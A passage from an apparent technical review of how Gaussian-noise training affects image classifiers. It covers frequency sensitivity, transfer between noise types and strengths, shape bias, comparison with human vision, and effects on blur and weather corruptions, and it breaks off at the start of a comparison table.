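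Fine detail helps classify clean images, so a network that stops using it loses useful information. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on images containing only the highest frequencies. Accuracy was above 50%, although the remaining detail was nearly invisible to people. When they kept only the lowest frequencies, the images looked like blobs of colour, but accuracy was still above 30%. Training on clean images favours fine or coarse features only according to how well they predict the label.

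### The Fourier heat map

To find out which frequencies a trained network is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues disturbed its input with one wave at a time:

1. Choose a wave and scale it to a fixed Euclidean length.
2. Add it to each test image, with a random sign in each colour channel.
3. Measure the network's error rate on these images.
4. Repeat for other frequencies and directions, and plot each error rate as one coloured cell, with the lowest frequencies at the centre.

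On CIFAR-10 they used 1,000 test images and a length of 4, which makes the values in a channel rise and fall by about 0.18. On ImageNet they used the whole validation set and a length of 15.7, which makes the values rise and fall by about 0.1. The ImageNet map covers only the 63 × 63 lowest frequencies out of 224 × 224.

The noise-trained networks were trained with noise on every image, with σ drawn between zero and a maximum of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet. The ordinary networks made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, some waves cut accuracy to below 30%. Soklaski and colleagues report that waves of length 4 raised the error rate of a similar ordinary network on CIFAR-10 to 68% on average and, in the worst case, to 90%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

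Noise training greatly reduced errors at high frequencies on both datasets, but slightly increased them at the lowest frequencies. The improvement at high frequencies is larger than the training noise alone would suggest. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical strength of only 0.1 along any single wave, because its energy is spread over 1,024 components per channel. The test waves were 40 times as strong, and training had not included such regular stripes.

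The loss at low frequencies is easy to overlook on the heat map because the central 3 × 3 square covers only 9 of the 1,024 cells on a 32 × 32 map, yet natural images have much of their energy there. Yin and colleagues therefore ran a second test with random noise confined to a band of frequencies and scaled to a length of 8 in each channel, which is typically 0.25 per pixel. With a bandwidth of 3, the noise contained only the nine lowest-frequency components and looked like a smooth tint or shadow across the picture. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors on these images as the noise-trained one. When the noise contained only high frequencies, the noise-trained network did far better.

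This fits the account well. Less than 1% of white noise's energy is in those nine components, so noise training does almost nothing to prepare a network for broad shadows. The training also makes the network rely more on the coarse structure that such shadows disturb.

Yin and colleagues' results show that low-pass filtering, which lets coarse patterns through and blocks fine ones, only partly describes what noise training does to a network. They also trained networks on clean images with a low-pass filter in front, and the accuracy of these networks can be compared directly with that of the noise-trained ones.

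| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, shot noise | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 67.7% | 76.2% | 44.9% |
| Low-pass filter | 92.4% | 74.5% | 70.8% | 49.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 92.3% | 74.3% | 69.6% |

The filter lowered clean accuracy more than noise training did and protected much less against noise. On ImageNet it passed only the 45 × 45 lowest frequencies, about 4% of the total, and so removed about 96% of the energy of white noise. The remaining noise still lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 49.0%. Noise training must therefore block fine detail and also make the network better at using the coarser frequencies when they are noisy.

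### Noise with the frequencies of fog

Training on Gaussian noise makes networks worse at handling fog, which is a low-frequency corruption. If only frequency mattered, training on low-frequency noise should protect against corruptions like fog. To test this, Yin and colleagues measured how strongly the benchmark's fog changes each frequency in CIFAR-10 images and generated random noise with the same typical strength at each frequency. They then trained a network on this "fog noise" and tested it on fog.

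| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Training on fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

Accuracy on fog fell at every severity, dropping from 74.3% to 46.3% at the most severe. The network's heat map showed that training had made it more resistant to low-frequency waves, but resistance to these separate components of fog did not make it robust to fog itself.

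Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies (fine detail) much more easily than low frequencies (coarse structure), because natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. This explains why low-frequency noise is hard to train against, but it doesn't fully explain why a network that resists low-frequency waves does worse on fog.

Another likely reason is that a corruption's frequency spectrum doesn't show how the corruption relates to the image. Loss of contrast is the clearest example. Halving the contrast subtracts half of the image's own variation, so every outline stays in place but becomes fainter. Random noise with the same spectrum adds blobs unrelated to the outlines. A network that learns to handle these blobs learns little about faint outlines and might even learn to ignore them.

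Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, found evidence that fits this explanation. They took an 18-layer network trained on 100 ImageNet classes with AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each image, and fine-tuned it on images with altered contrast, which is also mainly a low-frequency change. The network improved on fog, frost and brightness, and its error on clean images stayed at 11.8%. Low-frequency training can therefore help with low-frequency corruptions, if the change is of a suitable kind. The contrast training also helped with some types of noise, which the frequency explanation alone would not predict.

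Soklaski and colleagues added waves of all frequencies to AugMix training. On CIFAR-10, with test waves of length 2, this reduced the average error from 28% to 9%. The error for the single worst wave fell from 83% to 15%, so the heat map became almost flat. On the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-100-C, the 100-class version of the benchmark, accuracy rose by more than ten percentage points for several noise and digital types. But it fell for contrast and, more surprisingly, for impulse noise, which is a sum of these waves.

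A network isn't linear, so its response to a sum of waves can differ greatly from its responses to the individual waves. Soklaski and colleagues ask whether robustness to certain waves reliably predicts robustness to corruptions made of them. The fog experiment and their own impulse-noise result suggest that it does not. The heat map still describes a network's sensitivities well, but it is a poor basis for choosing training noise.

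### Keeping fine detail while resisting noise

A heat map shows how much a disturbance at each frequency harms a network, not how much information the network takes from that frequency. A network could in principle use fine detail in clean images and still cope with noisy ones. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) examines both properties. Its method, Patch Gaussian, adds Gaussian noise only within a randomly placed square, so the rest of the image keeps its fine detail. The paper compares this with adding noise to the whole image and with Cutout, which replaces a square with a uniform colour.

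The researchers made heat maps of the final error and of how much each wave changed the first layer's output. They then tested CIFAR-10 networks on images that contained only high frequencies.

- Noise on the whole image made both the first layer and the final answer less sensitive to high frequencies. The first layer had no filters for fine patterns, and the network did badly when only fine detail was available.
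- Cutout encouraged the first layer to use fine detail, but the final answer remained sensitive to high-frequency disturbance.
- Patch Gaussian let fine detail through the first layer, yet the final answer was relatively robust to high-frequency waves. With only high frequencies available, it did about as well as the ordinary network.

These results show that a network can resist noise without ignoring fine detail, which helps explain why patches can improve clean accuracy. The contrast with whole-image noise is probably exaggerated, though, because Gontijo Lopes and colleagues trained the whole-image network in this comparison with σ up to 1.0, whereas their tuning procedure had selected a maximum of 0.1. They report that the network's output became less sensitive to high frequencies at all noise strengths, but the loss of fine-pattern filters in the first layer may be much smaller at ordinary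 settings.

Jang and colleagues took VGG-19, a 19-layer network already trained on clean ImageNet photographs, and trained it further on a mixture of clean and noisy images from 16 categories. They found almost no change in the first layer. To see where robustness arose, they compared each layer's response to a clean image with its response to a noisy version. The effect of the noise grew from layer to layer in the ordinary network, while the effect of Gaussian noise shrank in the noise-trained one. The two networks began to differ clearly only at the fourth layer.

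Jang and colleagues propose that the later layers average out noise that is unrelated from pixel to pixel by combining signals over larger areas. This would also explain why noise training protects better than a fixed low-pass filter. The disagreement about the first layer may come from differences in training. Jang and colleagues' network started with working filters for fine detail, which remained useful because it still received clean images during training. Such filters are much less useful when nearly every training image has very strong noise.

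### Saliency maps, attention maps and gradients

Saliency maps colour each pixel by the size of the input gradient, so bright areas are where a small change would most affect the output. Attention maps serve a similar purpose for vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and calculate how much weight to give each one.

Wiemann and colleagues show such maps before and after their fine-tuning, which alternates clean and noisy epochs. In a ResNet-50 trained with salt-and-pepper noise, saliency spread from a few pixels to more of the object. In a vision transformer trained with Gaussian noise, attention moved from spurious details, such as the snow in a corrupted picture, to the object. In one picture with two dogs, it shifted to the dog that matched the label.

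The ResNet maps are consistent with the frequency account, but the evidence is very limited. There are only three images for each architecture: one clean, one corrupted and one artistic rendition. Wiemann and colleagues also describe the transformer's new attention as sharper in the text but more uniform across patches in the caption. Each architecture is shown with a different type of noise, so differences between their maps could come from the noise or the architecture.

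Wiemann and colleagues' suggested explanation for the transformer is that Gaussian noise smooths out faint large-scale features and pushes it towards finer, local ones. Yin and colleagues found the opposite shift, but only in convolutional networks, which build up their features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. A Fourier heat map of the transformer before and after noise training would test this explanation much better than three attention maps.

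Earlier research reported that adversarially trained networks have input gradients that look meaningful to people, with visible traces of the object instead of scattered dots. Yin and colleagues suggest that low frequencies may explain this, because a well-known method for visualising what a network responds to also favours low frequencies to produce recognisable pictures. By the same reasoning, noise training would also make gradients more meaningful. But Yin and colleagues conjecture this only about adversarial training, and they examined the frequencies of attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained networks, not noise-trained ones.

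### Shape and texture

Texture consists largely of fine detail, so a network that relies on it less might rely more on shape. Researchers test this with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among the answers that match either the shape or the texture, the shape bias is the share that match the shape:

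shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People have an average shape bias of 96%. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) found shape biases of 93% and 99% for classifiers built from two diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. To test whether noise was responsible, they trained an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet with diffusion-style noise. This is Gaussian noise of widely varying strength, with the image's pixel values scaled down as the noise grows.

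| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on 17 altered test sets | Agreement with human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| Noise in training | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
| Noise in training and testing | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

The last column measures whether the network and people make mistakes on the same images, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Training alone accounts for 36 points of the 57-point rise from 21% to 78% that Jaini and colleagues emphasise. This is a large effect and the clearest evidence that noise training moves a network from texture towards shape. The other 21 points appeared only when the test images also contained noise, which hides texture directly, whatever the network has learned.

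Networks can also develop a strong shape bias without noise training. Jaini and colleagues also tested Parti, an image generator that doesn't work by removing noise, and found a shape bias of 92%.

Despite the greater shape bias, accuracy on the altered test sets, which include sketches, silhouettes, blur and noise, rose by only one point, and agreement with human errors rose slightly. The network with the highest shape bias, in the last row, had the lowest accuracy and the least human-like errors. In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) also found that shape bias did not reliably improve robustness. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes with 39 kinds of altered images, including noise. Networks with more shape bias usually did better on sketches and other changes of style, but worse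 on images degraded by effects such as noise and blur. A shift towards shape may therefore accompany robustness to noise without causing it.

### Comparison with human vision

Jang and colleagues compared people and networks on images mixed with either Gaussian noise or noise that had the same frequency spectrum as natural images, which gives it large, cloud-like blobs. They tested 20 people and eight ordinary networks on 800 photographs from 16 categories. They then calculated how much of the mixture had to be image, from 0 (only noise) to 1 (only image), for half of the answers to be correct.

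| | Gaussian noise | Cloud-like noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Ordinary networks | 0.535 | 0.446 |

People needed less of the image than the networks did with both kinds of noise, and they coped better with Gaussian noise than with cloud-like noise. Seven of the eight networks coped better with cloud-like noise. This would be expected if ordinary networks depend on fine detail, which Gaussian noise damages most. The result also independently supports the frequency account, because it comes from realistic mixtures of waves rather than single stripes.

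After training on clean images and images with Gaussian and cloud-like noise, VGG-19 performed better on Gaussian noise than on cloud-like noise, as people do. It also did better than all 20 people on both types of noise. This comparison is a little unfair because the network had trained on exactly these noises. Finding the same type of noise harder is also only weak evidence that the network and people see in a similar way.

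In a second, more demanding experiment, another 20 people watched each photograph emerge slowly from Gaussian noise and pressed a key when they recognised the object. Jang and colleagues compared the noise level at that moment with the level at which a network succeeded on the same photograph. The correlation was 0.24 for an ordinary VGG-19 and 0.53 for the noise-trained one. Practice with the 16 categories can't explain the difference, because the ordinary version had received the same amount of extra training on clean images. But the correlation between two groups of people was 0.94, so the noise-trained network still doesn't capture most of what makes one photograph harder for people than another.

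The participants also marked the parts of each image that they had relied on. On nearly clean images, both networks relied on parts similar to those the participants marked. In strong noise, only the noise-trained network still did.

Jang and colleagues scanned the brains of eight people who looked at 16 photographs, shown clean and with each type of noise. They tested whether images that produced similar brain activity also produced similar activity in the networks. From the fourth layer upwards, the noise-trained network matched the brain data better, in both early and later visual areas. Sixteen photographs are a small sample of what people see. In a commentary on the study, *Noise increases the correspondence between artificial and human vision*, Thompson (2021) regards noise as a useful way to test and refine models of human vision, because ordinary networks can equal people on clean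 images and still fail on noisy ones.

The same research group later considered whether noise is needed. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* suggests that ordinary networks may be vulnerable to noise because they depend on high-frequency texture. It compares brain responses to noisy objects with the responses of networks trained on blurred images. Blur removes fine detail without adding noise, so these networks can help separate two possible causes of the human-like behaviour: less reliance on texture and training on noise.

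## Does training on one noise protect against another type or strength?

Training on one noise often protects against another type or strength, but a well-known early experiment found almost no transfer between two noises that look alike to people. Later studies used different training recipes and found considerable transfer. The disagreement most likely comes from combining very strong noise with training from scratch, though no study has varied these factors one at a time. A network trained at a single noise strength σ can also do worse on weaker noise.

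### A failure between similar noises

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. They trained ResNet-50 networks from random weights, each on a different kind of distortion. The distortions included salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise, which adds an independent number, drawn evenly between −w and w, to every pixel. For each training image, they picked one of eight strengths at random.

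They then tested the networks on every distortion at an intermediate strength (w = 0.35 for uniform noise and p = 0.2 for salt-and-pepper noise). Random guessing among the 16 categories gives 6.25% accuracy.

| Training images | Clean colour | Clean grey | Uniform noise | Salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean colour | 96.7% | 87.8% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Uniform noise | 8.1% | 9.8% | 80.3% | 6.2% |
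| Salt-and-pepper noise | 10.4% | 10.3% | 10.2% | 79.4% |
| Half uniform noise, half clean colour | 97.9% | 94.0% | 84.6% | 6.2% |
| Half uniform, half salt-and-pepper noise | 10.2% | 11.4% | 85.4% | 89.6% |

Both single-noise networks learned their own noise well. For comparison, people scored only 45.6% on the uniform-noise images. Geirhos and colleagues didn't measure people on salt-and-pepper noise, but informal comparisons suggested a similar score. Each network scored at or near chance on the noise it hadn't trained on. The network trained on both noises handled both, so ResNet-50 can learn both.

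Training on more kinds of distortion barely helped. Two further networks were each trained on eight of the nine distortions, including clean colour images, blur and rotation. The one trained without salt-and-pepper noise scored 13.6% on it, and the one trained without uniform noise scored 11.0% on that noise.

Jang and colleagues point out that this study used the same photographs for training and testing. That may have inflated the scores on the trained noise, but it can't explain the failures on the other noise.

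### How strong was the noise?

Before adding uniform noise, Geirhos and colleagues turned the images grey and cut their contrast to 30%. This limits pixel values to between 0.35 and 0.65, which leaves room for moderate noise without clipping. According to the supplement to *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, they prepared the salt-and-pepper images the same way. A difference in colour or contrast therefore can't explain why a network trained on one noise failed on the other.

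Reducing the images to 30% contrast makes both noises much stronger relative to the picture than they would be at full contrast. Uniform noise with w = 0.35 has a standard deviation of 0.20, which on these images is as strong as σ ≈ 0.67 on an ordinary photograph. Salt-and-pepper noise with p = 0.2 changes the low-contrast images by about 0.22 per pixel (root mean square), so the two test noises were nearly equal in size.

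Some training images were far noisier. Four of the eight salt-and-pepper levels replaced at least half of the pixels, and the highest replaced 95%. At the highest uniform level, w = 0.9, the program clipped 44% of the pixels. Many training images therefore hardly showed what their labels named.

The two networks trained on a single noise also failed on clean photographs, even grey ones. They did better at 5% contrast, scoring about 29% against the ordinary network's 13%. Their training had included noise-free images, but only at 30% contrast. They were evidently fitted closely to the range of pixel values in training. Networks that can't recognise a clean photograph are a poor test of transfer between noises.

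This doesn't explain the fourth row of the table. The network trained half on clean colour images recognised clean photographs almost perfectly but still scored 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise, so including clean images in the batch was not enough to produce transfer.

### Transfer after fine-tuning

Rusak and colleagues got a very different result with Gaussian noise. They started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, added noise to half of each batch, and tuned σ, which worked best at about 0.5.

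To measure robustness, they drew a noise pattern for each test image and scaled it up until the network misclassified the image. They recorded the Euclidean length of the noise at that point and took the median over the test set. These lengths are much larger than the CIFAR-10 distances given earlier because a 224 × 224 image has 150,528 values, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

The table below gives these medians for Gaussian noise, uniform noise and an "adversarial noise" that a small network learns to generate. The last column gives accuracy on ImageNet-C's impulse noise, taken from *Appendix to Increasing the robustness of DNNs against image corruptions*, a companion to Rusak and colleagues' paper.

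| Training | Clean accuracy | Gaussian | Uniform | Adversarial noise | Impulse noise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.0 | 39.1 | 15.7 | 24% |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 74.8 | 74.9 | 31.8 | 57% |
| Gaussian, five values of σ | 76.1% | 130.1 | 130.7 | 24.0 | 64% |
| Adversarial noise | 76.0% | 136.7 | 137.0 | 95.4 | 64% |

Training with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 nearly doubled the amount of uniform noise the network tolerated, from 39.1 to 74.9. The Gaussian and uniform columns are almost identical in every row. This similarity is not very surprising, because each filter in the first layer of ResNet-50 computes a weighted sum of 147 values, from 7 × 7 pixels in three channels. A sum of many independent random numbers is close to normally distributed whether the numbers are Gaussian or uniform, so the two noises are almost indistinguishable in the first layer's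 output.

Impulse noise is a harder test because it changes few pixels, so a filter's sum depends on one or two large errors and its distribution is much less like a normal one. Gaussian training still raised accuracy on impulse noise from 24% to 57%, almost as high as the 58% on Gaussian noise. Training on speckle noise, a form of Gaussian noise that is stronger in brighter pixels, transferred less completely, with accuracy of 55% on Gaussian noise and 49% on impulse noise.

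### Learning the most damaging noise

Other kinds of noise may do more harm than Gaussian noise of the same size, so Rusak and colleagues trained a noise generator, a small network of about a thousand weights that turns Gaussian random numbers into a new kind of noise. Its filters process one pixel at a time, so the noise in different pixels is independent, but the noise in the three colour channels of the same pixel can be correlated.

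Against the ordinary ResNet-50, the learned noise needed a median length of about 16 to cause a mistake, compared with 39 for Gaussian noise. Adversarial noise training then makes the classifier and the generator compete:

min_θ max_φ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_δ [ L( f_θ(clip(x + δ)), y ) ], with δ drawn from p_φ and ‖δ‖ = ε

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, φ for the generator's weights, and p_φ for the noise distribution that the generator produces. The steps are as follows:

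1. Initialise the generator so that it produces Gaussian noise.
2. Update the generator to raise the classifier's loss, scaling its noise to a fixed length of 135. That is the average length of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 after clipping.
3. Update the classifier on a batch in which 50% of the images are clean, 30% carry the generator's current noise and 20% carry noise from earlier versions of the generator.
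4. Alternate between steps 2 and 3, and replace the generator with a fresh one every third of an epoch.

Step 3 includes the earlier noises so that the classifier stays robust to them. Step 4 uses new generators to keep the search from settling on only one type of noise. This method searches for a noise distribution and draws from it at random, whereas ordinary adversarial training searches for a separate perturbation for each image.

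The method raised the median for adversarial noise from 15.7 to 95.4 while clean accuracy stayed about the same. Rusak and colleagues tested the finished classifier with four new generators trained against it, so the 95.4 isn't limited to noise the classifier was trained on.

Training on Gaussian noise of varied strength seems to provide much of the gain on familiar noises with less computation than adversarial noise training. With five values of σ between 0.08 and 0.38, it came close to adversarial noise training on Gaussian and uniform noise and equalled it on impulse noise. It was far behind only on adversarial noise, whose distribution is chosen to exploit the network's weaknesses. There it scored 24.0, even lower than the result for σ = 0.5.

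### Why a single strength is risky

The table also contains an odd result for the network trained at σ = 0.5. During training, the network saw clean images, at distance 0, and noisy ones, at a distance of about 135, but half of the test images became misclassified at a distance of 74.8 or less, where the noise is weaker than the training noise.

The geometry of Gaussian noise explains this. In an image with d values, the noise has a length close to σ√d, and that length varies very little from draw to draw. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.05, it is 0.05 × √3,072 ≈ 2.77, with a standard deviation of only about 0.04. Individual pixels change by different amounts, but practically every noisy copy lies at nearly the same distance from the clean image, in a thin shell around it.

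Training on such copies lowers the average loss on the shell but does not guarantee a lower loss inside it. Kireev and colleagues call the result σ-overfitting, because the network does best at the noise strength used in training and worse at weaker or stronger noise. For example, their CIFAR-10 network trained with σ = 0.05 noise on every image had its lowest loss at a noise strength just below 0.05.

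When only half of the images get noise, the network also trains on clean images, which lie at the centre of the shell. In Kireev and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, given earlier, σ = 0.1 on half of the images beat σ = 0.05 on all of them, slightly on clean images and clearly on CIFAR-10-C (85.0% against 80.5%). The two runs differ in both noise strength and the share of noisy images, but each σ was the best of five tried for its share, so the comparison is between two tuned settings. Including clean images apparently made it possible to use noise twice as strong.

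The effect was more severe on larger images. On 100 ImageNet classes, adding noise to every training image never helped. The best σ was 0.001, the smallest value tried, and it gave 46.7% accuracy on the corrupted test images, compared with 47.5% for ordinary training. Adding noise to half of the training images gave 55.2%.

Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that the half-batch remedy is incomplete. On the larger images, the half-batch network's loss still peaked at about σ = 0.2, where it was 1.6 times its value at σ = 0.45. This closely fits the oddity in Rusak and colleagues' results, since a distance of 74.8 corresponds to σ ≈ 0.2 in images of that size. The network had learned to handle clean images and strong noise, but remained weaker on the noise levels in between. Training with five smaller values of σ covers this range, which would explain why the median rose to 130.1.

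Jang and colleagues found the same pattern in VGG-19. Fine-tuning the network on a single noise level made it better on strongly noisy images but worse on clean ones. Adding clean images to the training made it robust over a wide range of noise levels. The best noisy images for training were 20% picture and 80% noise. With only 10% picture, the network had trouble learning.

Noisy images may not need to make up half of the training data. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues found that most of the improvement on salt-and-pepper test images came from raising the share from 0 to 10%, after which the loss levelled off. They used small CIFAR-10 images and measured average loss, so the best share could well differ for other images or measures.

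### What explains the disagreement?

Rusak and colleagues attribute Geirhos and colleagues' negative result to much stronger noise. The studies also differ in starting weights and use of clean images. The table below compares the recipes relevant to transfer to salt-and-pepper noise. Relative strength is the noise's standard deviation before clipping, divided by the fraction of contrast left in the picture.

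| Study | Starting weights | Highest relative strength | Full-contrast clean images | Transfer to salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos, uniform noise | Random | 1.7 | None | None |
| Geirhos, uniform noise and clean colour | Random | 1.7 | Half | None |
| Jang, Gaussian noise | Pretrained | 0.67 | Some | Good |
| Rusak, Gaussian noise | Pretrained | 0.5 | Half | Good |
| Kireev, Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.1 | Half | Good |

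Jang and colleagues' result is the most informative, because they copied Geirhos and colleagues' method for making the salt-and-pepper test images. Their training images were also grey, with even less contrast (20%), and the noise was as strong relative to the picture as in Geirhos and colleagues' uniform-noise test. Their network still did much better on salt-and-pepper noise than an ordinary one, so grey images, low contrast and noise of this strength don't rule out transfer.

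Pretraining can't be essential either. Kireev and colleagues trained from random weights, and their half-batch network averaged 89.8% accuracy on the three noise types of CIFAR-10-C. If its accuracy on Gaussian and shot noise was no higher than on clean images (93.2%), its accuracy on impulse noise was at least 83%. But their images were small and the noise was mild.

The remaining explanation is a combination of random starting weights and heavy noise. A network that starts from random weights and trains mostly on very noisy images may build its features around that particular noise. For example, uniform noise is bounded, so at moderate strengths the training images never contain pixels far outside the usual range. A pretrained network already has features that respond to objects and can adapt them. Mild noise leaves enough of the picture for a new network to learn such features without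 pretraining. This explanation fits all five rows, but five experiments with different images, networks and noises can't establish it.

The test noise may also have been too strong to reveal some transfer. The ordinary network scored at chance on both of Geirhos and colleagues' test noises, so a small gain in robustness might not have raised the score. An improvement would be easier to see on ImageNet-C's impulse noise, where a network with ordinary training scores 24%.

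A comparison on Inception v3, another image classifier, distinguishes transfer from general robustness. The appendix to Rusak and colleagues' work compares their recipe with that of Ford and colleagues, who trained from scratch with noise on every image and σ drawn between 0 and 0.4.

| Inception v3 | Gaussian noise, before and after | Impulse noise, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, from scratch, σ up to 0.4 | 36.6% → 40.3% | 34.7% → 37.7% |
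| Rusak, fine-tuned, σ = 0.4 on half the images | 42.0% → 60.8% | 38.5% → 59.4% |

With both recipes, accuracy on impulse noise rose about as much as accuracy on Gaussian noise, so transfer was nearly complete. The recipes differed in how much robustness the network gained. The appendix also reports, without giving numbers, that training ResNet-50 from scratch gave worse results than fine-tuning. Both observations favour fine-tuning, at least on ImageNet.

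### Testing both directions

None of these later experiments trained on salt-and-pepper noise and tested on Gaussian noise. But Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023) tested transfer in both directions in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*. They trained three convolutional architectures with several families of random noise on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. One family sets a fraction of the values to 0 or 1, which is salt-and-pepper noise drawn separately for each channel. Another adds random changes with a limited Euclidean length and closely resembles Gaussian noise.

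Networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise became very robust to it, but they gained less robustness to the other noise families than networks trained on any other noise. Training on any of the other families protected well against the rest, but not effectively against salt-and-pepper noise.

Siedel and colleagues explain this by how much the noise types overlap. A random salt-and-pepper change almost never falls in the region that the Gaussian-like noise covers, and vice versa. When noise families do overlap, protection transfers between them.

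Gaussian-like noise may also have transferred poorly to salt-and-pepper noise because the training noise was too small. On CIFAR images, the Gaussian-like training noise had a length of at most 2.5, about the same as σ = 0.045. The salt-and-pepper tests replaced between 0.5% and 12% of the values, which moves a mid-grey image by 2.0 to 9.6. Most of the test images were therefore further from their originals than any noisy training image was. Kireev and colleagues' better recipe used Gaussian noise of length 5.5 and did well on impulse noise, so stronger training noise might have narrowed the gap.

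Noise size is a less convincing explanation for why salt-and-pepper training protects poorly against other noise, because Siedel and colleagues also tested noise that people can barely see. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, such noise raised the error rate by 12.4% relative to clean images after ordinary training and by about 8% after salt-and-pepper training. After training with any of the other noises, the increase was essentially zero. A network can evidently learn to handle a few corrupted pixels and still be sensitive to tiny changes across the whole image.

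Training on several noises avoids having to choose a single type or strength. Siedel and colleagues mixed salt-and-pepper, Gaussian-like and uniform noise, each at ten strengths. The table shows the DenseNet's results on CIFAR-100, with the noisy error averaged over nine noise families.

| Training | Clean error | Average noisy error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.2% | 53.7% |
| Salt-and-pepper, 1% of values | 24.1% | 45.6% |
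| Gaussian-like, length up to 2.5 | 29.0% | 35.1% |
| Mixture of three noises | 26.0% | 28.4% |

Training on the mixture led to fewer errors than training on the stronger Gaussian-like noise, on both clean and noisy images. The mixture had an advantage because it contained three of the nine test families, at the same strengths as in the test. But training on the strongest test noises was apparently not essential. Training on another mixture, with all nine families at only the five weakest of the ten strengths, still gave an average error of 29.9% on noisy images and an error of 24.6% on clean ones.

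## Does noise training help against blur, weather and other corruptions?

Noise training often helps against corruptions other than noise, especially those that damage fine detail, such as pixelation and frosted glass, but it often makes models worse on fog and low contrast. The better recipes gain an average of four or five percentage points across all non-noise corruptions. Newer and larger networks reach similar robustness without noise training, and few studies have measured how much it still helps them.

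### Results by corruption type

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained the previous section's Inception v3 with σ up to 0.4. The table shows its accuracy on corruptions they applied in memory, averaged over the five severities. These scores are higher than those in the previous section, which came from the benchmark's stored JPEG files. The table omits motion blur, snow and frost because of software problems.

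| Corruption | Ordinary training | Noise training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 38.7% | 67.5% | +28.8 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0% | 66.4% | +28.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% | +27.2 |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% | +13.0 |
| Pixelation | 42.8% | 51.8% | +9.0 |
| JPEG compression | 56.2% | 63.6% | +7.4 |
| Elastic stretching | 46.8% | 51.6% | +4.8 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% | +3.1 |
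| Zoom blur | 31.6% | 33.0% | +1.4 |
| Brightness | 68.6% | 68.8% | +0.2 |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% | −6.0 |
| Contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% | −6.2 |

Noise training raises average accuracy on the nine non-noise corruptions from 46.4% to 49.4%. However, it lowers accuracy on fog and contrast, and these losses grow with severity. It reduces accuracy by about two points in the mildest fog and by eleven in the most severe, from 51.0% to 39.6%. The losses on fog and contrast are consistent with a network that relies more on coarse structure.

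The pattern is more extreme on CIFAR-10-C. Ford and colleagues trained a wide residual network with Gaussian noise of σ up to 0.1, which raised accuracy on glass blur from 51.1% to 79.6% and on JPEG compression from 77.2% to 90.0%. But accuracy fell from 92.2% to 58.9% on contrast, from 90.4% to 71.5% on fog and from 81.2% to 71.6% on motion blur. At the most severe contrast setting, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 19.4%.

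Ford and colleagues report that noise training raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 76.3% to 81.2%, but that average includes three types of noise. Average accuracy on the other twelve corruptions fell from 80.7% to 79.4%, so the noise types account for the entire gain. Training with σ up to 0.4 lowered even the full average to 74.7%, below that of ordinary training.

### Scores without the noise types

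Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.5). Its average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 49.4% on all of ImageNet-C, and from 42.3% to 47.1% with the three noise types left out. Those three types make up a fifth of the benchmark but account for about 62% of the overall gain.

The score that excludes the noise corruptions is the fairer test, because training on Gaussian noise gives the network an advantage on all three noise types. That score still slightly overstates the benefit, because Rusak and colleagues chose σ by its results on ImageNet-C.

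Accuracy also improved on most of the non-noise corruptions. It rose from 45% to 55% on pixelation, from 39% to 47% on defocus blur, from 36% to 42% on zoom blur and from 38% to 44% on frost. It rose by only two points on snow, fell by two on fog, and stayed the same on contrast and brightness.

The small loss on fog may come from the test images rather than from including clean images in each batch. Ford and colleagues found greater damage, but their Inception v3 also lost almost nothing on fog and contrast when tested on the stored JPEG files that Rusak and colleagues used.

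The next table compares noise training on ResNet-50 with AugMix, the blending method mentioned earlier, and with stylised training. Stylised training repaints photographs in other visual styles so that texture becomes a poor clue to the label. The last row combines it with a variant of adversarial noise training in which the noise in neighbouring pixels can be correlated.

| Training | Clean accuracy | All 15 corruptions | Twelve non-noise corruptions |
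|---|---|---|---|
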